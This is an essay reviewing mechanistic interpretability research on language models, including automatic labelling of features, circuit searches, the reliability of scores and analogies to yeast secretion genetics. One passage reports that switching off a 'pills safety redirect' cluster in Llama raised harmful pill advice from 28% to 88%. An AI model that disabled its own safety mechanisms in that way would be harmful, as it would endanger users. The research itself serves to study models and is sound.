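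A test with known answers is more informative. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions such as "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is", half about American states and half about countries. To answer in two steps, a network has to get from Birmingham to Alabama, then to Montgomery. The pipeline produced a supernode for the intermediate place in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two of the other three, it missed a suitable feature, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none.

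GPT-5 mini could in principle have supplied the label from its stored knowledge that Birmingham is in Alabama. The instructions forbid this, and a made-up label would not explain why suppressing the labelled features lowered the probability of the right answer. Still, the task suits the method, because the missing step is always the name of a place and the model is instructed to prefer specific names to general categories.

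### Coherent labels that explain nothing

The same pipeline did badly on arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by two parallel routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the answer. Patel and colleagues ran about 200 addition problems through Gemma-2-2B and had a language model classify the resulting labels. Only 12 of 1,885 supernodes had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after individual digits or symbols in the question, and others had labels such as "year digits" or "digits and currency".

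Some of this may be due to the change of model, since Gemma may not necessarily add the way Claude does. The pipeline also ignores a feature's layer, its position in the prompt and what it connects to, all of which people use. A feature that handles carrying a one may look like just another digit feature when the only evidence is five texts full of numbers.

These uninformative supernodes still scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. The scores measure whether a group's members resemble one another, so a group of features for the digit 4 easily scores well. The scores don't show whether the labels explain how the network adds.

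### Grouping features by causes and effects

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) grouped components, in this case single MLP neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, by what they do in the graph. For each prompt, they calculated how much each input token contributed to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each of the five most likely outputs. They call this pair of lists an attribution profile.

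Their reason was that activating texts can be misleading. After the first three layers, the eight tokens before a neuron became active were often not enough to explain why. A neuron can also influence an output many tokens later, which its activating texts would not show.

To compare two neurons on a prompt, the method calculates the similarity a of their inputs and the similarity b of their outputs, replaces any negative value with zero and combines them as

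similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", so a is 0.9, but push the output in different directions, so b is −0.3. A plain average would be 0.3, which might put them in one group. The formula gives 0, which keeps them apart. An algorithm then divides the neurons into clusters, though a person has to choose how many. With 64 clusters for the capital questions, almost no pair within a cluster had entirely opposite effects, compared with about 10% of pairs under k-means, a standard clustering method.

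To label a cluster, one language model proposes 20 descriptions, and another uses each description to predict the cluster's profile. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, and the highest-scoring description becomes the label. Arora and colleagues compared these labels with an expert's on eight supernodes that people had put together. The model's labels averaged 0.77 on inputs and 0.81 on outputs, while the expert's averaged 0.78 and 0.65. The model's advantage on outputs is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same score had already been used to choose the best of its 20 descriptions.

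They also applied the method to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about pills. In their tests it did so 28% of the time. When they switched off a cluster labelled "pills safety redirect", the rate rose to 88%, just as the label would suggest. Other labels were poor guides:

| Cluster label | What the label suggests when switched off | Harmful answers when switched off |
|---|---|---|
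| Pills safety redirect | More harmful answers | 88% |
| Medication safety deflection | More harmful answers | 0% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | Fewer harmful answers | 56% |

A label can describe a cluster's profile accurately and still mislead anyone who uses it to predict the effect of an intervention. The profile comes from gradients, which measure the effects of very small changes, while switching a cluster off is a large change that other neurons may respond to.

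### Grouping by response to new prompts

A third approach is to see how a feature behaves on prompts chosen for the purpose. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) had a language model write four or five short variations on each original prompt. They recorded where each feature was most active and labeled it by fixed rules. They took a feature to represent a particular content word if it always peaked on that word, a broader concept if it peaked on several related words, and a relationship if its activity was spread over the whole prompt. A feature in the later half of the network that peaked on words like "is" or "the" just before a particular content word got a "say" label.

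One feature in the capital-city graph peaked on the word "is", so on that prompt alone it looked like a detector for "is". On the variations it also peaked on "the" and "as". The next word at these positions was "capital", so the rules labelled the feature "Say (capital)". Researchers can trace every label to the threshold that produced it and correct the rule if they disagree, which is harder with a label that a language model wrote.

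Birardi and Paulo also tested labels by intervention. They suppressed the features labelled with one state, its city and its capital, amplified the corresponding features for another state, and checked whether the network named the second state's capital. It did for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% when they used random features from the same layers. On a set where they could use human labels for one side of the swap, the two kinds of label did about equally well. On other subjects, the success rate was 78% for fictional characters and their authors, 42% for products and company founders, and 19% for paintings and the painters' first names.

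These are best-case rates, because the researchers tried seven combinations of supernodes for each pair, adjusted the strength and kept the best result. They treated the random controls similarly, so the labels clearly pick out features that matter. But the rates don't prove that each label is right, because some combinations include features that promote the answer directly, and amplifying those could produce the new capital even if the label for the state were wrong.

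### Scores that change with the sample

Researchers use automatic scores to decide which labels to trust, so it matters how repeatable those scores are. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 autoencoder features at a time in two language models, using four common metrics. They then changed one part of the procedure at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that wrote the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions.

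They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

Variance within a feature is how much its score changes when someone repeats the procedure. If features differ from one another by a standard deviation of 0.05, and repeated scores for a single feature have a standard deviation of 0.15, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0225) = 0.1. van der Ben and colleagues regard anything below 0.5 as poor. When the only change was to draw new examples from the same texts, the ICC ranged from −0.08 to 0.35. Rewording the descriptions reduced reliability much less, with ICCs of 0.65 to 0.93 for three of the metrics.

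The problem is hard to see in scores averaged over many features, which stayed fairly steady. On three of the metrics, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random selections would, or less. Together, the choices of procedure also explained more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did, so differences between autoencoders in two papers may mostly reflect how each team did its scoring.

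For supernodes, this suggests trusting little besides large differences between average scores. The gap between Patel and colleagues' supernodes and random groups is far too large to be sampling error, but the difference of one or two points from human annotators isn't meaningful. Scores are less reliable for choosing which individual features to study.

Repeatability is also an easy standard to meet. Birardi and Paulo cite 2025 work by Heap and colleagues, who found that features from randomly initialised transformers, which have learned nothing and so have no mechanisms worth naming, can score about as well as features from trained ones.

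### From a hit list to a biological function

Biologists have had to name the results of large screens for much longer. Their standard tool is enrichment analysis, which checks whether a hit list contains more genes with a certain function than chance would put there. The functions come from databases such as the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary of biological terms that curators and automated methods have linked to genes. If N genes could have been hits, K of them carry a term, and the list has n genes, the probability that at least k carry the term by chance is

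P(X ≥ k) = Σ<sub>x≥k</sub> C(K, x) C(N − K, n − x) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose a screen of 20,000 genes produces 20 hits, and 100 genes in the genome carry the term "DNA repair". By chance, the list should include 0.1 of them. The probability of finding four or more is about three in a million. That is still convincing after testing 10,000 terms, since chance would produce a result this extreme only 0.03 times.

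When a gene has no known function, biologists often infer one from its partners, a method they call guilt by association. Replogle and colleagues used it to match C7orf26 to the Integrator complex. Grouping features with similar attribution profiles follows the same reasoning.

Both methods favour genes that people have already studied. A list of 20 genes without annotations cannot be enriched for anything, however important the genes are. Gillis and Pavlidis showed in 2011 that the number of functions already recorded for a gene predicted surprisingly well whether it had another, even without any information about its partners. This may explain much of the apparent success of guilt by association.

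The annotations are very uneven. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) used a small set of chemical, physical and biological properties of human genes, along with what biologists knew about related genes in other animals, to largely predict how many publications each gene had. Many of those properties had made genes easier to study in the 1980s and 1990s, and biologists have tended to keep studying the genes they started on.

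Automatic labels for networks have a similar bias. A language model can only describe a feature using concepts it has learned, and Patel and colleagues instruct their model to discard groups that describe grammar or sentence structure unless they are central to the prompt. This makes a graph about state capitals easier to read, but it would also remove a mechanism that people have no good word for, and removing it would make the graph look tidier.

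### A minimal cell with 149 unexplained genes

Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues (2016), in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, showed that a complete list of a cell's parts can fall far short of explaining how the cell works. They tried to build a bacterium with only the genes it needs to live and grow at a reasonable rate, starting from a synthetic *Mycoplasma* genome with about 900 genes. Their first design, based largely on what biologists already knew, did not produce a living cell. They then disrupted genes at random to find which ones the cell could lose, and had to put some back because pairs of genes could replace each other.

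The final genome had 473 genes, fewer than the genome of any other organism that can grow by itself in the laboratory. The team could not assign a specific function to 149 of them, almost a third. They knew only the general type of activity for 84 of these, for example that a protein transports something across the membrane but not what it transports, and they had no idea what the other 65 did.

Progress since then has been slow. In 2019, Breuer and colleagues reconstructed the metabolism of a slightly larger version of the cell with 493 genes, about 90 of which still had no clear function. In 2021, Pelletier and colleagues identified seven genes that the minimal cell needs to divide into cells of normal size and shape. Two were familiar division genes, but the other five had no known specific function, so biologists knew that normal division required them but not what they do.

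A circuit search ends in a similar position, though the evidence that its parts are sufficient is arguably weaker. The minimal cell team showed that their list of genes was sufficient by building a living organism from it, while a circuit's sufficiency depends on how researchers measure faithfulness.

### Checking labels against biology

No reference work lists the features a language model should have, so researchers check labels against human judgement or other models. Single-cell models are transformers trained on the gene activity of millions of individual cells, with genes as their tokens. They allow a better check because biologists can compare their features with decades of pathway databases and perturbation experiments.

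Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained autoencoders on two such models, Geneformer and scGPT. He tested the 20 genes on which each feature was most active for enrichment against five databases. In Geneformer, 52% of 82,525 features matched at least one known process or set of interactions, as did 31% of 24,527 in scGPT. To check whether the labels reflected how the model used the features, he switched off 50 well-annotated Geneformer features one at a time. For the median feature, this changed predictions for the genes covered by its label 2.4 times as much as predictions for other genes.

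In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov then looked for connections between features by switching off 120 Geneformer features and recording which later features changed. When both connected features had annotations, they shared at least one term 53% of the time. He considers this far more than chance would produce, but he had picked the 120 features for their rich annotation, and some connected pairs have over 100 terms in common. Features with that many terms will often share one by chance. The rate also depended heavily on the autoencoder. It rose to 69% with autoencoders trained on more tissues, and stayed there when he ran a different set of cells through the model.

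*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) removed the selection by tracing all 4,065 sufficiently active features in one Geneformer layer. Eight of the 20 features with the most connections had no annotation, so a search that began with annotated features would have missed them. Kendiukhov presents this as evidence that important features are often obscure. However, 46% of all features in that layer lacked annotations, so the best-connected ones were, if anything, slightly more likely than average to be annotated. He also claims to have found 27 times as many connections as the earlier study, but the comparison is unfair because the earlier total came from 120 features in four layers.

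In a harder test, Kendiukhov used the circuits to predict which genes should rise or fall when a cell loses another gene, and compared the predictions with perturbation data from the screen by Replogle and colleagues. The predicted direction was right for 56.4% of 282,250 gene pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between the predicted and actual sizes of the effects was 0.038. For 36 of 599 genes, the predicted targets responded more often than expected at the 5% level, but about 30 would pass that test by chance. Results were similar for proteins that control other genes. Of the 48 tested, only 3 had features that responded specifically to their loss.

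The labels therefore agree well with the databases but poorly with the experiments. Kendiukhov's explanation is that the models have learned which genes tend to be active together, a pattern that pathway databases partly reflect, but not which genes control others. If so, the circuits could accurately describe models that are wrong about cells. Although biological data can reveal that a model is wrong, testing a description of its circuits requires intervening on the model.

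## From a list of parts to a mechanism schema

Kendiukhov's labelled circuits were poor at predicting what happens when a cell loses a gene, and the minimal cell still contains genes whose function nobody knows. But in the 1980s and 1990s, biologists did turn the hits from one yeast screen into a mechanism schema that covers cells from yeast to humans. Their method suggests what a circuit search would need in order to do the same.

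### Twenty-three genes for secretion

Cells export many of the proteins they make. Around 1970, George Palade's group used radioactive labels and an electron microscope to follow newly made proteins through animal cells. The proteins enter the endoplasmic reticulum (ER), a network of membranes inside the cell, then pass through the Golgi apparatus, a second set of membranes, and reach the cell surface in vesicles, which are tiny membrane bubbles. Spang (2015), in *Anniversary of the discovery of sec mutants by Novick and Schekman*, recalls that such images did not show which proteins carry out this transport.

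Novick, Field and Schekman (1980), in *Identification of 23 Complementation Groups Required for Post-translational Events*, looked for the proteins that secretion requires by breaking secretion in yeast. Yeast cannot grow without secretion, so they needed mutants that secrete normally at 25 °C and fail at 37 °C. An earlier search through randomly chosen mutants had found only two. Cells of the first mutant kept making protein at 37 °C but stopped getting bigger, which made them about 5% denser. To find more, the researchers mutated yeast at random, warmed the cells for three hours, spun them in a liquid that separates cells by density, and kept the densest 1–2%.

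They then tested the survivors for two enzymes that yeast normally secretes. Without the density step, 2 of 5,600 colonies had trapped one of these enzymes, invertase, inside the cell. After the density step, 188 of 18,500 colonies had, nearly 30 times the rate. They crossed the 188 mutants and sorted them into 23 groups, each probably corresponding to one gene.

A list of 23 genes would have explained very little. The researchers also looked at the mutant cells under an electron microscope after two hours at 37 °C and saw membranes building up in all but one group. Ten groups filled with vesicles 80 to 100 nanometres across, and nine had an overgrown ER. Two mostly made a previously unseen cup-shaped structure, which the team named the Berkeley body, and one had a mixture of all three. When the cells returned to 25 °C, most mutants released much of the trapped invertase, even though a drug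 stopped them from making more. The built-up membranes were therefore probably stages of the normal route and not debris.

The researchers knew they had missed some genes, because five of the 23 groups contained only a single mutant. Their density step also threw away mutants that die quickly at 37 °C and mutants that stop secreting but keep growing in size.

### Putting the steps in order

Within a year, Novick, Ferro and Schekman had assigned the 23 genes to steps along the route. Combining two mutations in one cell shows which step comes first, because the earlier block hides the later one. If proteins pass through the ER before the vesicles, a cell with both defects should have only an overgrown ER. Macmillan's textbook section *Yeast Mutants Define Major Stages and Many Components in Vesicular Transport* sorts the mutants into five classes by where proteins get stuck, and reports that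 double mutants established the order.

Three of the nine groups with an overgrown ER had also made patches of much smaller vesicles. Kaiser and Schekman (1990) explained this in *Distinct sets of SEC genes govern transport vesicle formation and fusion* by dividing the genes for early transport into two sets. Cells need one set to form the vesicles and the other to fuse them with the next membrane, so a cell that lacks a gene from the second set still makes vesicles but cannot fuse them.

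Genetics could place a gene at a step but could not establish what its protein did there. To find out, Schekman's laboratory rebuilt parts of the process outside the cell, including vesicle formation. James Rothman's laboratory had meanwhile reproduced transport through the Golgi with extracts of mammalian cells, and had purified a protein called NSF that the extracts needed for fusion. Eakle (1989), in *Characterization of the SEC18 Gene of S. cerevisiae*, isolated one of the 23 yeast genes and found that yeast cannot grow without it. That gene turned out to encode the yeast version of NSF, so the two laboratories had found the same part, one by studying mutants and the other by purifying proteins.

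Other hits also fell into place. According to *Membrane Trafficking in the Yeast Saccharomyces cerevisiae Model*, a review of this research, six of the proteins named after the screen belong to a single complex, the exocyst, which ties vesicles to the cell surface before they fuse with it. Spang adds that a few of the 23 proteins work at every fusion step along the route. The result is a schema that biologists can write in one line:

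a coat shapes a vesicle → the vesicle travels → a tether holds it at its target → the two membranes fuse

The coat, the tether and the target are placeholders. Different proteins fill some of them between the ER and the Golgi than between the Golgi and the surface, but the sequence is the same. It is also much the same in yeast and humans. Schekman and Rothman shared the 2013 Nobel Prize for this research with Thomas Südhof, who studied how nerve cells release vesicles.

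It took a long time, though. By 2015 biologists understood in general what all 23 proteins do, but Spang expected that understanding how cells regulate the route could take another 35 years.

### How the hits became a schema

Darden's 2002 paper describes three strategies for discovering mechanisms: schema instantiation, forward and backward chaining, and modular subassembly. With hindsight, all three are recognisable in the work on secretion.

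In schema instantiation, researchers start with an abstract outline and fill in its placeholders. Palade's route from the ER to the cell surface was such an outline, so Novick and colleagues could ask where on a known route each mutant was blocked, rather than having to invent a pathway to explain their mutants.

Chaining means reasoning from a stage that researchers understand to the one before or after it. If a cell is full of vesicles, a biologist can reason backward to infer that the step that makes them still works, and forward to infer that something that normally empties them is missing. Both conclusions are guesses about activities, and the biologist can use them to decide what to look for next.

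Modular subassembly means building a mechanism from parts whose function is already known from elsewhere. Once biologists knew that Sec18 (the yeast version of NSF) is needed for fusion at one step, they could look for the same machinery at the other steps.

Wang and colleagues relied heavily on the same strategies when they built the IOI circuit by hand. They worked backward from the name movers to whatever directed those heads' attention, and they recognised induction heads as a module from earlier work. ACDC automates the patching and also moves backward from the output, but only as a search order. It never uses what one component does to infer what an earlier component must supply, which is the reasoning that connected one patch to the next in the manual analysis.

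### A radio and a microprocessor

Two well-known critiques suggest that removing parts may teach us very little. In a 2002 essay, *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?*, the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined geneticists removing a radio's parts one at a time and naming each part after the effect of removing it. One finds a wire whose removal stops the music, follows it to the aerial and declares the aerial the most important component. Another finds a second aerial that seems just as important. They argue until a colleague discovers the switch between FM and AM, which determines which aerial the radio needs. Even then, they cannot repair a radio that has all its parts but is badly tuned. Lazebnik thought biologists lacked a formal language, like an engineer's circuit diagram, for describing how parts connect and what values they take.

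Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording went further in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by doing the experiment on a system for which they had the complete diagram. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385, about 11%, mattered for only one or two of the games.

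The chip's transistors form adders, registers and other simple units that every program shares, so none of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor". A transistor seems specific to Donkey Kong if only that game needs a certain operation while starting up. An engineer would describe the chip as a cycle: fetch an instruction, decode it, carry it out and store the result. The three hit lists do not suggest this cycle. Jonas and Kording also tried several standard analyses from neuroscience, which did not reveal the chip's architecture either.

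They conceded that a brain is slower than a microprocessor, far more parallel, and evolved rather than designed. But they argued that neuroscience's methods should still work on a simpler system whose wiring is fully known. The argument applies with more force to neural networks, because interpretability researchers have always had the diagram that Lazebnik said biologists were missing.

A better answer to Jonas and Kording is that their readout was uninformative. When they lesioned the chip, they recorded only whether a game started. If Novick and colleagues had measured only whether their yeast grew at 37 °C, they would have found 2,830 temperature-sensitive mutants among the dense cells but could not have picked out the 485 that were unable to secrete. Novick's group learned the pathway from what accumulated inside the cells. Small test programs, such as one that adds two numbers, would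 also have been better than video games, because each game uses a large part of the chip.

Neuroscientists have had some success with this approach. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Li and colleagues on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, neural activity on both sides of the motor cortex predicted the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Each side can evidently restore the other's activity. The experimenters found this by combining two perturbations and recording the activity in between, much as the yeast biologists did.

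### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues made similar measurements in a language model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may work out the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it may have memorised it. The attribution graph contained a path for each possibility. In the two-step path, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for the word "capital" to promote "Austin".

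The researchers grouped and labelled the features before they intervened, so they could not fit the labels to the results. They then inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but hardly affected a group that promotes naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened the features for naming a capital without affecting the Texas features. When the researchers inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that was not a capital.

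Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer. Any direct effects before that layer are bound to agree with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's answers.

In their next, more informative experiment, they ran the prompt again with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph with features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

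To see why this matters, let s(city) be the state a city is in and c(state) the capital of that state. The two explanations are

two steps: answer = c(s(city))

memorised: answer = m(city)

where m is a table with an entry for every city. For Dallas, both give Austin. If the table is complete, both give the right answer for every other city too, so no ordinary prompt can separate them. A faithful subgraph cannot separate them either, because faithfulness only requires the subgraph to reproduce the network's answers. The explanations disagree only when someone changes the state and leaves the city alone. With the state forced to California, two steps lead to Sacramento, while the table still gives Austin.

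The swap shows that the later part of the network can take a different state and output its capital, which is what makes "state" a placeholder in a schema and not just a label on a group of features. Inhibiting the Texas features would not have shown this, because "Austin" would also become less likely if those features merely strengthened an answer that came from somewhere else.

The test does not measure how often the model uses the two-step route when the shortcut is also available. It also covers only the second step, so the evidence that Dallas normally supplies Texas comes from the inhibition experiment. The placeholder seems to work better for some places than others, since the researchers had to intervene more strongly when they inserted places that were not US states. They also swapped only the place, not the relation. If the relation is also a placeholder, replacing the features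 for "capital" with features for "largest city" should produce "Houston".

A program could run such tests. Birardi and Paulo's swaps between pairs of states already relied on automatic labels. A circuit search could also use the swap as its readout. Most searches measure how far a patch moves the network away from its original answer, but they could instead measure how far it moves the network towards a specific new answer that a hypothesis predicts. Someone would still have to propose that the state is worth swapping.

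### Different signals for the same task

A schema is only useful if it covers more than one circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* tests this by tracing a separate circuit for every IOI prompt. Its method, ACC++, starts from the score that makes a head attend from one position to another:

score = x<sub>d</sub><sup>T</sup> Ω x<sub>s</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> (x<sub>d</sub> · u<sub>k</sub>) σ<sub>k</sub> (v<sub>k</sub> · x<sub>s</sub>)

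Here x<sub>d</sub> is the residual stream at the position the head writes to, x<sub>s</sub> is the stream at the position it reads from, and Ω combines the head's query and key weights. A standard decomposition splits Ω into channels, each with a direction u<sub>k</sub> for the writing position, a direction v<sub>k</sub> for the reading position and a strength σ<sub>k</sub>. If x<sub>d</sub> measures 3 along u<sub>k</sub>, x<sub>s</sub> measures 1.5 along v<sub>k</sub> and the strength is 2, the channel adds 9 to the score. Because the stream is a sum of earlier outputs, the method can measure how much each earlier component contributes through each channel. It then removes the most important of these contributions until the head no longer attends to the reading position.

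The researchers used 15 prompt templates with different wording and varied whether the right answer was the first or second of the two names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters by the order of the names, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters, mostly by wording. Makou and colleagues call such clusters "prompt families".

Head 9.9, a name mover, appears in both of GPT-2's clusters but receives very different signals in each. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same signal at the final word, "to", and this match makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". When the right answer is the first name, this signal would favor the wrong name, so head 9.9 relies on vaguer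 cues about parallel structure.

Whether these are two mechanisms or one depends on how abstract the description is. Marking the second name does not fully explain even the Jack and Kelly prompt, because the network must also detect that the second name is the right one, which depends on which name occurs twice. The three-step schema of detecting the repeat, suppressing the repeated name and copying the other one may therefore still hold, with a different signal in the middle placeholder. Similarly, a biologist would call vesicle transport one mechanism even though the tether at the Golgi differs from the one at the cell surface.

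But a schema saved in this way can become too vague. "Find some cue that singles out the right name, then copy that name" would fit almost any network that does the task, and it would predict almost nothing. It would also be a mistake to treat every difference as a separate mechanism, since the 75 copying circuits looked different but computed the same thing. To decide between the two readings, a researcher could give head 9.9 the signals from a prompt of the other kind and check whether it attends to the wrong name. If the two kinds of signal fill the same placeholder, each should redirect the head in a predictable way.

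The descriptions of the signals are also tentative. One language model wrote them and another judged them. By the researchers' criterion, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 31% in the larger Gemma-2-2B.

Translating the prompts gave a similar result. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped first by the order of the names and only then by language. The circuits largely shared components, but many signals were specific to one language. More closely related languages also had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and distance in the language family tree. However, four languages make only six pairs, and English is the only one that isn't a Romance language, so English alone could account for much of this pattern.

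### The same algorithm at different sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) asked in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* whether the IOI algorithm persists when the heads that carry it out change. They used the Pythia models, which come with 154 checkpoints saved during training.

Individual attention heads often changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. As heads lost a function, others took it over, and the model's performance on the task did not decline.

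To test whether the algorithm had also changed, the researchers worked out the circuit by hand in the fully trained model, then measured how much of each step's effect passed through the expected type of head. For example, if cutting the S-inhibition heads' connections to the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.5, and cutting the connections from every earlier head that could influence the name movers lowers it by 2.5, the S-inhibition heads account for 60% of that step. Once the circuit had formed, these shares stayed fairly stable throughout training, generally above 50% and above 70% for the circuit's last step. They were also high in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

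The result from Tigges and colleagues is the best evidence so far that a schema from one small network applies to others. But their test was easier to pass than a fresh search would have been, because they counted only heads that behaved like the types they expected and would not have recognised an unfamiliar schema. A share of 60% also leaves room for other mechanisms to account for the rest.

The circuits also differed between models. The smallest model analysed in this way, Pythia-160M, had no duplicate token heads in its circuit, although larger ones did. Negative name movers lower a name's score in both GPT-2 small and the Pythia models. In GPT-2 small this hurts the answer because they act on the right name, but in the Pythia models it helps because they act on the wrong name, which occurs twice. Someone who assumed that these heads play the same role in Pythia as in GPT-2 small would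 be wrong.

Both studies include Pythia-160M. Its circuits vary with the wording of the prompt, but most of the effect passes through the same types of head. These results are compatible because the steps can stay the same while the edges and signals vary.

Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied simple tasks and a single family of models. Many more algorithms might solve a harder task, but the small models that make such studies practical could not do it.

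### Findings without common descent

Biologists have good reason to expect a yeast finding to apply to people, because yeast and humans inherited their secretion machinery from a common ancestor. A biologist who knows the yeast gene can look for a similar sequence in the human genome. Biologists can also test whether one species' version of a protein works in another. In *The OsSec18 complex interacts with P0(P1-P2)2 to regulate vacuolar morphology*, researchers put the rice version of Sec18 into the yeast mutant that lacks a working one. The yeast grew at 37 °C again, but some of its internal compartments looked sunken, so the rice protein apparently did not fully replace the yeast version.

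Separately trained networks have no common ancestor, so researchers can't use the number or weights of GPT-2's head 9.9 to find a counterpart in Pythia. Each network starts from different random weights and develops its own directions in the residual stream. A head moved from one network to the other would therefore read from and write to the wrong directions. Researchers have to find corresponding parts by testing what they do in each model.

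Some networks do descend from others, since a later version from the same training run inherits the weights of an earlier one, and a fine-tuned model inherits the weights of the original. The stability of the IOI algorithm during training is comparable to inheritance, although heads still changed roles. Its presence in Pythia models of different sizes is closer to convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages arrive at the same solution because they face the same problem. The Pythia models had the same architecture and training data, so they were trained on nearly identical problems.

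Convergence is a poorer guide to parts than descent, but it may reveal more about principles. Yeast and humans may share a protein only because neither lineage replaced it. If networks that began with different random weights all learn to suppress the repeated name, something about the task, the data or the architecture must favour that solution. Researchers can find out which only by checking whether the same schema appears in networks that differ in each of these respects.

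### Describing cases or finding principles

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, think the field puts too little effort into principles. They begin with two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and published explanations that both seemed valid but contradict each other. To choose between explanations, they collect the qualities that philosophers of science have valued and check how far current interpretability methods aim for them. They find that these methods often neglect simplicity, unification and general principles.

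They also neglect co-explanation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi define as

co-explanation = log [ P(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub> | E) / Π<sub>i</sub> P(x<sub>i</sub> | E) ]

where E is the explanation and the x<sub>i</sub> are observations. It measures how much better an explanation accounts for the observations together than one by one. Suppose a researcher gives even odds that a swap to California will work and even odds that a swap to Georgia will. If each state has its own mechanism, the probability that both work is 0.25 and the co-explanation is log 1, or zero. If a single mechanism handles all states, the swaps succeed or fail together, so the probability is 0.5 and the co-explanation is log 2. Both explanations do equally well on each swap considered separately. The formula rewards only the one that ties them together.

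A separate circuit for each prompt does poorly by this standard, no matter how faithful each circuit is. An online collection of thousands of circuits for thousands of clusters also does poorly, particularly since some clusters turned out to mix several mechanisms.

It is less clear that interpretability should aim for laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a valid explanation in this field must trace a causal chain step by step rather than cite a general law, but they also count it as a virtue when an explanation appeals to general laws or universal principles. A mechanism schema may be a reasonable compromise. It describes a causal chain and covers many cases, but it can have exceptions, as DNA → RNA → protein does. Biologists used such schemas for vesicle transport without needing a universal law of secretion.

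Williams and colleagues add that researchers should not expect one correct level of description. A step in a mechanism usually has a mechanism of its own. The firing of a nerve cell, for example, depends on channels that open and close. The most useful level depends on whether someone wants to control a model's answers, predict how it will behave in new situations or detect deception. For GPT-2's IOI circuit, the three-step schema and the list of signals into head 9.9 can both be right.

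### Rules for moving from evidence to mechanism

Hu and colleagues propose more discipline in how researchers reach such descriptions. They ask them first to work out how much a result depends on the way they measured it. Beyond that, they set out five principles:

1. Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.
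3. Distinguish whether a component matters from what it does.
4. Distinguish what components do from how they are organised.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the choice of unit.

ACDC and EAP mostly provide evidence that a component matters, which is only half of the third principle. Hu and colleagues illustrate the other half with songbirds. When experimenters suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, its singing breaks down immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions downstream, so the breakdown was misleading evidence about what the silenced region does. The backup heads in the IOI circuit cause the opposite problem by hiding the effect of a component that does matter.

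They ask researchers who assign a role to a component to name the operation it supposedly performs and to derive predictions from that operation, including which quantities should change and which should stay the same. The Dallas experiments largely meet this requirement. A list of edges above a threshold does not, because the only prediction it supports is that removing those edges will do damage.

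The principles are sensible, but most restate good practice from neuroscience, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether people who follow them reach better conclusions. They also offer little guidance on how to form a good hypothesis. Darden's strategies are more helpful for that, because a researcher can use them to decide what to try when one placeholder is empty and its neighbours are filled.

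### Automating the hypotheses as well

If what's missing is a hypothesis, an obvious response is to automate hypothesis generation too. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents to do this. One agent proposes hypotheses, drawing on a database of 13,000 studies of how AI models work and a much larger database covering other sciences. Another turns each hypothesis into an experiment, using a library of 32 methods. A third checks whether the result holds when the method, data or model changes. If it doesn't, a fourth decides whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment. People choose the topic and the standards for success, and can intervene during the process.

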